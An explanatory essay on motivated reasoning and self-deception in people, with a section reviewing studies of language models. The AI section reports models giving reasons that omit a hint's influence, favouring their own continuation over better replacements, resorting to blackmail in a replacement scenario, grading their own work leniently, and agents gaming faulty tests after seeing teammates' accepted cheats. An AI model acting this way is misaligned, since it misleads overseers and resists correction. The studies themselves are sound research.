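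In one question, participants read that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and guessed the rate for 2016. Their guess had to be the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source had sent it, and estimated the probability that it was True News. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

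If a participant's guess of 60 is her median estimate, she should expect each source to be equally likely to tell her that the true figure is higher or lower, so neither message gives her a reason to trust or distrust its source. A Republican who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama may still trust the message that the true figure is higher.

In the main analysis, 897 people who preferred one party to the other rated messages on nine political topics. They rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that didn't, roughly 62 against 53 per cent. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more than neutral ones, and unwelcome messages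 about 5 points less. Wishes therefore seem both to increase trust in welcome messages and to reduce trust in unwelcome ones, which the saliva experiment couldn't show.

Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, but they didn't trust it more on neutral topics. If someone has guessed too high, a message saying the answer is even higher can only come from Fake News. Thaler's explanation is that motivated reasoning had helped push her guess too high, and the same motive then made her trust a message that pushed it further.

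Participants probably weren't just cheering for their party. Half of them could revise their guesses after seeing the message, and they followed it more often when it suited their party. Someone who only wanted to make a political statement could already have done so with her first guess. Some participants may have given their average estimate instead of their median, but the effect was much the same when guesses were exactly midway between people's upper and lower bounds, where the average and median should be close. It also wouldn't matter if people thought that Fake News sent messages at random, because both messages would still be equally likely after a median guess.

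An explanation that is harder to exclude is that people may give a hasty first guess, then think a little longer when the message appears and remember more reasons to agree with their party. Thaler found that they spent about the same time on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but this doesn't exclude the explanation, which requires only some extra thought about both kinds. A replication a year later, with predictions registered in advance, confirmed the main results, but it used the same procedure and so couldn't rule out this explanation either.

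The experiment is still the best evidence discussed here that political wishes affect how people weigh new information. A prior of 50 per cent favours neither answer, so neither ordinary use of priors nor Ann's mistake of using her prior twice can explain the difference.

### Wishes that seem to have no effect

Political messages can be pleasant or unpleasant, but they can also affect how people see themselves and their group. Thaler's *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) used the same method to isolate the effect of pleasantness, with questions such as how many children with a form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. Almost everyone would like the answer to be high, but few people's self-image depends on it.

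More than 1,500 participants trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same research, they trusted messages that suited their party 5.3 points more than messages that didn't. When told they had performed better than expected, they trusted the message 8.5 points more than when told they had performed worse.

These results agree with a prediction of Rigoli's model, that a reward for believing something affects belief but merely wanting it to be true does not. They fit less well with the idea that comfort alone is such a reward. In a separate survey by Thaler, most people expected good news of this kind to make people happier, so believing it should have been comforting. Perhaps the comfort was too slight to affect belief, or perhaps people distort their beliefs mainly to think well of themselves and to persuade others.

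Psychologists have also questioned the evidence that people are unrealistically optimistic about their own lives. Neil Weinstein reported in 1980 that people tended to rate their own prospects as better than average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn later argued that accurate people can produce the same pattern. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in 100, and everyone knows whether they will get it. If researchers ask them to compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher), 95 will correctly answer −3 and five will answer +3. The average answer is −2.7, so the group looks extremely optimistic although nobody is wrong. If the researchers asked for percentages instead, 95 people would answer 0 and five would answer 100, and the average would be 5 percent, which is the true rate.

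Other experiments seemed to show that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Hutmacher and colleagues report that Harris and several other researchers think this may be a statistical artefact of the designs, and that Garrett and Sharot published a rebuttal in 2017. Hutmacher and colleagues leave the dispute open. Thaler's result doesn't settle it either, because the good news in that experiment was mostly about other people.

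### Coherence without a wish

In Simon and Read's account (*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, 2023), an emerging conclusion can change how people see the evidence even if nobody wants it to be true. They represent a reasoning task as a network. Each belief, piece of evidence or feeling is a node, and its activation represents how strongly the person holds it. Links are positive between nodes that seem to go together and negative between those that seem to conflict. Activation spreads along the links until the network settles into a coherent state, in which the winning conclusion and everything that supports it are strong and the rest is weak.

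A stranger might read the student's thesis chapter and two reviews of it, one favourable and one critical. If the introduction seems clear, the stranger becomes slightly more inclined to think the whole chapter is clear. The favourable review fits this conclusion, so its writer begins to seem perceptive and the critic careless. These opinions of the reviewers then strengthen the conclusion further. The stranger could end up confident that the chapter is clear without caring whether the student ever finishes it.

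Simon and Read's theory allows wishes to matter, because preferences and feelings can be nodes too. A wish would then be one more thing for the evidence to fit. The theory is meant to cover motivated reasoning along with other biases. The process is usually helpful, because most decisions involve many cues that don't agree. But it can lead people to count the same support more than once, much as Ann did in reaching 87 per cent.

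Coherence could explain much of what happens in outcome-switching experiments. It explains Thaler's results less easily if only beliefs about the answer are involved, because a participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her median. If her attachment to her party is also in the network, it could lead her to favor one side, but then the account includes something very like a wish.

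Simon and Read also hold that reasoning should run from evidence to conclusion and never back. Taken strictly, this norm would forbid Ann from trusting the study less because of its conclusion, although Bayes' theorem requires her to. Hutmacher and colleagues find the same disagreement among other researchers. Some think it reasonable to scrutinize evidence more closely when it conflicts with well-founded beliefs, while others think people should judge evidence the same way whether or not they like it. The Bayesian answer seems right for Ann, but that depends on how she arrived at 90 per cent. If she trusted only sources she liked, her distrust of the study is biased too.

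### What remains unresolved

Hutmacher and colleagues think the basic effect is robust, but they leave open what sets off motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce it, and how to tell whether a particular bias comes from it.

They consider a threat to someone's identity the most promising trigger. A coffee drinker might reject bad news about coffee because she enjoys drinking it, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. Thaler's contrast between political news and news that is merely good supports the idea that identity matters, but other researchers have found similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self.

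How the shift happens is just as uncertain. People may apply different rules of inference to unwelcome evidence, or they may only examine it for longer. They may forget it because they dislike it or remember it so that they can argue against it, so how well they remember it doesn't clearly indicate a motive. Some researchers suggest that wishes affect only how people select and evaluate evidence, not the final step of updating their beliefs. This is close to Byrnes's view, while Alexander allowed wishes to affect the updating itself.

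Hutmacher and colleagues single out a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto for separating the effects of wishes and prior beliefs. Participants first reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some of them without knowing its results. The judgments of people who didn't know the results show how good the methods seem when there is no result to like or dislike. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. But people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works, and we can't tell which came first by measuring the two separately.

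### Assigning a motive at random

Researchers can avoid that problem by randomly assigning who has the motive. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that scholars now mostly agree that this is necessary, but argues that earlier studies hadn't cleanly done it. Little and Nunnari (2025) come close to doing so in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*.

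One test uses the order in which people receive the evidence. If one fact doubles the odds of a claim and another triples them, the odds rise sixfold whichever comes first. The order shouldn't matter to a Bayesian, but it may matter if one piece of information creates a motive that affects how people take in the rest.

In one experiment, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. They saw an argument about each proposal and the names of politicians from one party who supported it and politicians from the other who opposed it. An endorsement from the participant's own party, rather than the other party, raised support by about 12 points. The endorsement was no more influential when participants saw it before the argument than when they saw it afterwards, so what looks like partisan bias may be people treating the endorsement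 simply as evidence.

In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to argue for or against a proposal, with a bonus for a persuasive argument. Some learned their side only after reading four pieces of information. In that group, people assigned to argue for the proposal ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. The extra 5 points are the evidence of motivated processing, because the first 7 could come from writing the argument or from trying to please the researchers.

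It is less clear that participants wanted their side to be right. They wanted to write a good argument, so those who knew which side they were arguing may have paid more attention to the facts they could use. The beliefs they reported along the way support this explanation, although tests of their memory found no clear difference. People could therefore become biased just by looking for facts that help their argument.

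A decisive experiment would need to assign motives at random, measure each person's prior beliefs, and use evidence whose correct weight the researchers know. The best designs so far each lack at least one of these features.

| Experiment | Random motive | Priors measured | Correct weight known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler, trust in news | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tappin and colleagues, true or false signals | No | Yes | Yes |
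| Celniker and Ditto, judging methods | No | Yes | No |
| Little and Nunnari, assigned arguments | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers could combine these designs by assigning people a side to argue, asking for their median answer to a relevant factual question, and then sending them a message from either True News or Fake News. The median should already include any effect of the assignment on their prior beliefs, so if people still placed more trust in messages that helped their side, the motive would be the most likely reason. However, it would still be a motive to win an argument. Experimenters can't easily give people a deeper wish at random, but they can do this with a language model by training it to have a preference.

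## Do language models rationalize?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often change an answer because of something in the prompt and then give reasons that don't mention it. Some evidence suggests that these reasons also affect the answer. It is much less clear that a model wants to reach the answer it defends.

Researchers can ask a model a question, then ask it again in a new conversation with one sentence added. Unlike a person, the model has no memory of the first conversation, so any consistent difference comes from the added sentence. Researchers can also repeat the question a hundred times, measure what happens inside the model and read the reasoning it writes before answering.

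These experiments concern three kinds of behaviour. The student who lowers her pass mark has altered a test. If she tells her supervisor that the university recommends the lower mark, when she lowered it because she wanted to stop, she has given a false reason. If she repeats her excuses to herself until she believes them, she has persuaded herself with biased reasons. A model could do any one of these without the others.

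### Reasons that leave out a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this inside three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B).

Each model answered multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with a hint towards each option in turn. Some hints claimed an expert had indicated that option. Others made it look as if the model had already chosen it, and asked the model to explain its reasoning. The rest put the option in a formatting tag that labelled it as the correct choice.

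The models sometimes switched from their original answer to the hinted one but rarely to any other option, so the hints probably caused most of the switches. The planted earlier answer was the most effective hint, and the tag was the least effective. Models switched least often on algebra problems and most often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to make a case for several answers.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained a probe, a small separate program that makes predictions from the numbers a model computes internally. They excluded cases where the model's reasoning mentioned the expert or the tag. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could partly predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Given one case where the model would switch and one where it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 65 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model, questions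 and hint, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The probe used after the reasoning had to separate models that had switched from models that would have given the hinted answer anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with another language model, GPT-5 nano, which read the whole text. The probe used before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and the one used afterwards did better, although only slightly for Llama. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano couldn't get from their stated reasons.

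Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. In one test on Qwen, it was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle and right 95 per cent of the time near the end. This suggests that the model returns to the hint just before it answers. But such probes also worked when the hint had not swayed the model's answer, so a model can represent a hint without following it.

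A model that is unsure about a question is probably easier to sway, and the early probe may partly be detecting that uncertainty. Its result therefore doesn't establish that the models chose their answers first and invented reasons afterwards. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use cause the switching. Their study shows that models give reasons that omit a cause of the answer, but it doesn't show that those reasons affected the answer.

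Following a hint can also be sensible. If a model thinks A is 60 per cent likely and B 40 per cent, and an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time chooses B, the model should raise its estimate for B to 73 per cent. The hints in the experiment carried no information, because the researchers wrote one for every option, but the models had no way to know that. The experts' hints therefore raise the same difficulty as studies that confuse people's wishes with their prior beliefs. But it is clearly wrong for a model to present the answer as the result of reasoning that never mentions the expert.

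### When a model's own reasons move it

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased reasoning affects the answer. They gave a model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 pieces of reasoning, each on a different question, that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor, and moved each one to a prompt without the hint.

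They cut off each piece of reasoning after its first sentence, pasted that sentence under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The more of the biased reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

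This is good evidence that a model's own biased reasons can sway its answer, because the professor could now influence the answer only through the pasted text. Macar and colleagues suggest that the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often comes just before a model reconsiders, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. Similarly, people in the saliva experiment accepted good news sooner than bad.

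Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the test on the same model with medical questions. They studied 40 pieces of reasoning. For half of them, the model had been given an invented clinical claim, and for the other half, only a statement that a certain answer was correct. With the invented claim, the model typically reached a 50 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer after about 35 per cent of the reasoning. With the bare statement, it reached that point after 72 per cent. The invented claim seems to shape the argument from early on, while the bare statement seems to have more effect near the end. But the model may also settle on an answer late when it is given no hint, and the study had no comparison to rule this out.

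Both studies selected cases in which the hint had worked and the reasoning didn't mention it, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

### Roles and stakes

A hint points to an answer but gives the model no stake in it. Researchers have tried to create a stake by giving models a political identity, a business objective or a job they could lose.

Language models don't seem to reason much like partisans when they aren't assigned a persona. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning in people. No model's answers closely followed the human pattern, perhaps because the models had no party to be loyal to. But many models declined to answer so often that the researchers couldn't make some comparisons. Pate and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Dash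 and colleagues (2025), which found human-like motivated reasoning in models told to adopt a persona, such as someone with a particular political affiliation.

A business objective can also change a model's judgment. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So had eight models review documents from a fictional maker of cleaning products. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator was reassuring. In some prompts, So added that the model's main objective was to maximize profitability, and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious risks.

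With the profit objective added, the models recommended telling the board in 61 per cent of cases instead of 74 per cent, and rated the problems as less severe. They nearly always acknowledged the risk either way, but with the objective they used financial arguments to dismiss it in 36 per cent of cases instead of 24 per cent. Three of the eight models hardly changed their judgments.

A company may decide what deserves its board's time, so a model that reports less could just be applying a new success criterion. The severity ratings are more worrying, because a profit objective doesn't make an injury less serious. But, as So acknowledges, the ratings didn't distinguish harm to people from harm to the business.

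The study also found that a safety objective made almost no difference, which its author takes as evidence that the models weren't merely following instructions. But models that already give weight to safety may have little to change when told to do so, which weakens that argument. The experiment shows that the models' standards changed with the objective. They often cited profit openly, so it doesn't show that they hid their reasons, and it doesn't establish whether those reasons produced the recommendations.

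Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a more personal stake. Each of 23 models twice compared an existing AI system with a slightly better replacement, using the same test scores both times. The model was told once that it was the existing system and once that it was the replacement. Thirteen models reversed their verdict in their own favour in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

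Models often argued that switching would be costly or risky when they were the existing system, but dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. Dana's excuses at the newsstand had the same flaw. The reversals were most common when the replacement was only slightly better, which left more room for argument.

The models had effectively changed how much better a replacement had to be, and the reasons they gave hid the change. But a model given a role may treat the task as arguing for that side, as a lawyer would. A consistent verdict also isn't necessarily a good one. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores.

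More reasoning reduced the bias here. The model gpt-oss-20b reversed its verdict in 70 per cent of scenarios when set to reason briefly and in 38 per cent when set to reason at length. This goes against the idea that better reasoners are simply better at defending what they favour, although some models may have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested.

### Grading their own work

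Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes a model grades its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as graders on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test. They counted how often each model passed work that had failed a criterion.

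Some models were over 50 per cent more likely to pass a faulty output when it was their own. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 passed its own faulty code at about 20 times the rate for faulty code by unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, and 97 per cent of its verdicts on code were correct. A model may also make them without favouring itself, because if it misunderstood a problem when writing the code, it may misunderstand it in the same way when grading.

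Other researchers have found a less consistent pattern. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models. Eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge's uncertainty can look like self-preference, and proposes checking whether the judge is as likely to choose another model's wrong answer as its own. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference hold up under a stricter test of this sort.

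Changing the label on a piece of work avoids the problem of shared mistakes, because the work stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. This is better evidence that some models apply a looser standard to themselves, which they can do without giving any reasons, true or false.

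### How a standard drifts in a group

A model can also take its standard from others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. One of the visible tests for each problem was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report that the task was impossible.

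When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but other models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

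A cheat in the record could lead an agent to cheat by showing it how, or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid partly separated these explanations. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or verdict attached, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Apparent permission also mattered without an example to copy. Among agents that saw no cheat but read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

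Withdrawing the permission helped only partly. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. A teammate's warning worked much better before the cheat was accepted. With a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was marked as accepted.

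The looser standard could also carry over from one problem to the next. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. The model itself had not changed, and the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the looser standard seems to have depended on the conversation.

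These agents had replaced "solve the problem within the rules" with "pass the visible tests". That is closest to altering a test, though most of the cheating didn't require changing the test file. It isn't clear that the agents rationalized. Some cited their teammates' accepted work in their written reasoning, and that may well have been their real reason for cheating. They could have been imitating a teammate or guessing what the people in charge would tolerate, without preferring one conclusion to another.

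### Is "wanting" more than a description?

In most of these experiments, saying that a model "wants" an answer means only that a hint, role or label made that answer more likely. Migliarini and colleagues state that their measure captures what models choose, not their underlying motives.

A model's statements about its motives aren't reliable evidence either. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models facing replacement sometimes resort to blackmail. The models' written reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and had the models continue, repeating this until the idea stopped coming back. This hardly changed the decision to blackmail, which depended more on sentences in which the model formed a plan. The talk of survival looks like another false reason, so it doesn't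 prove that the models wanted to survive.

Training can produce something closer to a wish. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for one behaviour and found that the models came to reinterpret written principles that opposed it. A tendency that persists across many prompts and changes how a model interprets a conflicting rule plays part of the role that a desire plays in a person. This doesn't imply that the model feels anything or would be disappointed to fail.

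A model can rationalize whether or not it has desires, because a hint can distort its reasons much as a desire distorts a person's. Motivated reasoning, however, requires a desire. So if a professor's hint sways a model's answer, that is fairly good evidence of rationalization but very little evidence of motivated reasoning.

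## How can people deceive themselves without noticing?

People who loosen a standard to get the answer they want often sincerely deny doing so. The most likely explanation is that most of them never plan to mislead themselves. Wanting a particular answer affects how they look for evidence and how soon they feel convinced, and when they check their conclusion, they apply the same lenient standard again.

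### Two puzzles

Tom drinks every evening. In January he decided that his drinking would count as under control if he usually stopped at two glasses. By March he stops at two about one evening in three, and he carries the empty bottles to a bin at the far end of the street. When his sister asks, he sincerely tells her his drinking is under control.

If Tom deceives himself in the way he might deceive his sister, he must know that his drinking is out of control and also believe that it isn't. It is hard to see how anyone could do both, and philosophers call this the static puzzle. The dynamic puzzle is that he must carry out a plan to mislead himself, which ought to fail because he knows what the plan is.

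In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) traces both puzzles to the assumption that deceiving oneself works like deliberately deceiving someone else. A few philosophers accept this assumption and conclude that self-deception is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the comparison remains attractive because it distinguishes Tom's belief from an innocent mistake and helps explain why people hold him responsible for it.

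### A divided mind

In the 1980s the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs if a boundary in the mind keeps them apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* distinguishes this from believing a contradiction. Tom can believe that his drinking is under control, and also believe that it isn't, without ever putting the two beliefs together.

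Davidson also thought that the unwelcome belief helps to produce the welcome one. Tom would have no reason to look for comfort unless he saw that the evidence was against him. This explains why he doesn't leave the bottles outside his own house, as a man who simply thought he drank normally would. It also explains how he manages to change the subject just before his sister mentions a clinic.

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a stroke patient who may have shown two contradictory beliefs in a single answer. The patient seemed unaware of anything on his left. When researchers asked whether a target was present, he hesitated before saying no if there was none, but if there was one on his left, he said no very quickly. He had apparently noticed it and knew he needn't search elsewhere. However, this is one patient with brain damage, and noticing something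 may fall short of believing it is there. Mele makes a similar objection to experiments in which people failed to recognize recordings of their own voices but had the bodily reactions that usually accompany recognition.

A person can also hold the two beliefs at different times. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class today, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike has deceived himself on purpose without ever holding both beliefs at once. Tom has no time to forget, however, because he can pour a fifth glass and defend himself within the same minute.

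Davidson's answer requires only a boundary within Tom's mind, but it is unclear how knowledge on one side could guide the excuses on the other without Tom becoming aware of that knowledge. A less modest answer is that a hidden part of Tom knows the truth and chooses his excuses. That part would be acting like a second person, and we would still need to explain how it hides its plans from the rest of him.

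### Thresholds set by the cost of error

Mele denies that Tom needs either a plan or a second belief. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to believe something false, as Mele did when he made an honest mistake and told his son that the son's keys were on his desk. In another example, Beth is a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She likes looking at photographs of the two of them playing, and she turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was his favourite. She chooses which pictures to look at, but she does so for comfort and doesn't intend to deceive herself.

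Mele still has to explain why a wish would make people misread evidence, since doing so isn't pleasant in itself, as looking at happy photographs is. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012), he draws on a theory that the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman developed in the 1990s. They proposed that people test claims mainly to avoid harmful mistakes. A person has one confidence threshold for accepting a claim and another for rejecting it, and stops testing when she reaches either. The more she dreads a particular mistake, the more confidence she needs before she risks making it. She needs less confidence when further information would be expensive or tiring to get. In Rigoli's formula, the threshold also depends on what is at stake.

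Suppose Tom starts out undecided about whether his drinking is under control and treats each evening as evidence. A good evening, when he stops at two glasses, is twice as likely if his drinking is under control as if it isn't, and a bad evening is twice as likely if it isn't. He would hate to decide wrongly that he has a drinking problem, but deciding wrongly that he doesn't would do him no harm this week. He therefore needs to be only 65 per cent confident to accept that he is in control, but 95 per cent confident to accept that he isn't.

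One good evening raises his confidence that his drinking is under control to 67 per cent, which is enough for him to accept that conclusion and stop checking. To reach the opposite conclusion, he would need five more bad evenings than good ones. If his drinking is out of control and only one evening in three is good, he still has a 49 per cent chance of concluding that it is under control. If he required 95 per cent confidence for either conclusion, that chance would be 3 per cent.

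Tom does the arithmetic correctly and counts every evening until he stops, so he makes no mistake he could notice. He also isn't aware of applying a threshold. He thinks for a while and then feels convinced, presumably much as a stricter person would feel at 95 per cent. To discover that he had been lenient, he would have to know how much evidence he would have demanded for the unwelcome conclusion, and he stopped before he could find out.

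Mele adds that dreading a mistake can make someone look mainly for evidence on one side, even if he doesn't realize that this is a way to avoid the mistake. Following the philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures, Mele allows that self-deception may also require being wrong about one's own reasoning, by thinking that reason is directing the inquiry when a desire is. In that case, Tom could not deceive himself about his drinking without also being wrong about how he reached his view.

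When Tom first stops counting, the evenings he has counted favour his belief. Some philosophers would say he isn't yet deceiving himself, since his belief doesn't go against the evidence he has. Mele would allow that he is, if he missed the contrary evidence because of his own bias. On either view, he is deceiving himself by March, when he has been through weeks of bad evenings and no longer treats them as evidence because he considers the question settled.

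Gao's *Self-deception and pragmatic encroachment* separates the cost of believing something from the cost of believing it falsely. If Tom wrongly decided that he had a problem, he might waste money on a clinic, which is a cost of error and a fair reason for wanting more proof. But the shame of admitting a problem would be just as painful if the problem were real. Friedrich counts such immediate discomfort among the costs that shape how people test their beliefs, and this discomfort, rather than the risk of error, makes Tom's threshold for proof self-serving. He can't tell from how convinced he feels whether he is demanding more proof out of prudence or shame.

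The theory also covers people who deceive themselves into believing something they don't want to be true, which a simple desire for comfort wouldn't explain. If a jealous husband dreads being fooled more than he dreads accusing his wife unjustly, he may need little evidence to conclude that she is having an affair.

Some critics doubt that Mele can explain why strong wishes bias some beliefs but not others. They think a hidden intention must explain the difference. Mele replies with the example of Don, a scholar who wanted his article to be ready but revised it for another week. After a journal rejected it, he wrongly decided that the referees had misunderstood him. Don may have wanted the article to be ready as much as he wanted the referees to be wrong, but he was more afraid of submitting a bad article than of being unfair to referees. Mele also points out that a hidden intention would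 need explaining too, since something must have caused Don to form it after the rejection but not before he submitted the article.

Other critics think that Mele leaves out the inner conflict. They argue that a man who believed he was in control wouldn't hide his bottles. Mele answers that a suspicion that he isn't would be enough, and the thresholds show how Tom can have both the belief and the suspicion. At 67 per cent he has made up his mind that he is in control, yet he still sees a one in three chance that he has a serious problem. That would worry most people enough to make them avoid the neighbours. Mele's answer seems less satisfying if Tom's behaviour consistently fits the belief that he has a problem, and only his words fit the belief that he is in control.

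### Pretending to follow the evidence

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who, after about six years with nothing to show, told her friends she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw her drink in his face. She may have believed what she said, or she may have known he was right and resented hearing it said aloud. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think theories of biased reasoning have trouble explaining such anger, since people who had successfully biased themselves should be complacent.

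D'Cruz's view of rationalization as pretence fits the second reading of her outburst. On this view, Tom acts as if he were trying to reach the truth. He points out that he never drinks before six and that work will be calmer in April. He can't ignore the evidence entirely, because claiming to have been sober all month would spoil the pretence. But he doesn't check, for instance by counting his glasses, as he would if he wanted to find out. If his sister offered to count them for him, he might well be angry, because the offer would turn the pretence into a real inquiry.

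The philosopher Tamar Gendler has proposed a similar account of self-deception, in which a person pretends that something welcome is true instead of believing it, and the pretence guides much of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that someone who knows the truth and merely pretends otherwise hardly seems deceived, and is instead avoiding a thought. This objection is less damaging to D'Cruz, who was explaining rationalization, because people can rationalize without deceiving themselves.

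Pretence could also turn into belief. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model, a deep belief drives a person's actions, but she mostly can't inspect it, so she learns about herself partly from what she does and says. When Tom hears himself assure his sister that all is well, he can take his own words as evidence, reasoning that he wouldn't have said it otherwise. If he discounts the words because he knows why he said them, the attempt fails, and he keeps repeating the assurance without believing it. He may half believe it on some evenings and not on others.

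Of the three answers, Mele's best explains how people fail to notice that they are deceiving themselves, because on his account they have nothing to hide from themselves. Davidson's becomes more plausible as a person's evasions become more precise, and D'Cruz's fits someone who is still making excuses. All three could fit the same drinker at different times in a single year.

### The cold-water experiment

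In the best-known attempt to detect self-deception, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear the pain. They then told the students that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type is associated with a longer and healthier life. They told some students that people with the healthier type tolerate cold for longer after exercise, and others that they tolerate it for less time. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water.

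Students who thought that endurance was the good sign lasted about 12 seconds longer than before, on average, and those who thought the opposite gave up about 8 seconds sooner. Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't improve the heart, so they were changing the evidence about their health without changing their health. Most denied trying to do this. They had little reason to lie, because they answered anonymously and believed that neither experimenter would know the result of the other's trial.

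The few students who admitted trying to fake their results had less confidence in the diagnosis, according to the Stanford University News Service. Tversky called denial "an essential step" towards concluding that one is healthy, since a student would take no comfort in a result she knew she had faked. Doubt may also have made students more willing to admit faking, because those who had never trusted the diagnosis had less to lose.

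Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many students believed they hadn't tried to change their times and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele thinks the second belief is unnecessary, because a wish for good news could have both led the students to try and kept them from recognizing that they were trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register both the point where they would naturally have stopped and the faked one.

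A shift in the threshold for calling pain unbearable could answer this objection. Pain in cold water builds gradually, and each student had to judge when it had become unbearable. A student who hoped to last longer might have needed stronger pain before making that judgment, and one who hoped to stop early might have needed less. Neither would have had to notice when they would naturally have stopped, or choose to stop at a different time.

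Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, ran a close variation in which women believed that their tolerance of pain would reveal the future quality of their skin. The women shifted their tolerance in whichever direction implied better skin, but their ratings of their own effort shifted the opposite way. The researchers interpret this as denial, although the pain may have felt different to women who hoped to bear it for a longer or shorter time. A difference in pain can't explain their second experiment, which found the same pattern when people searched for hidden pictures in what they believed was a test of self-control.

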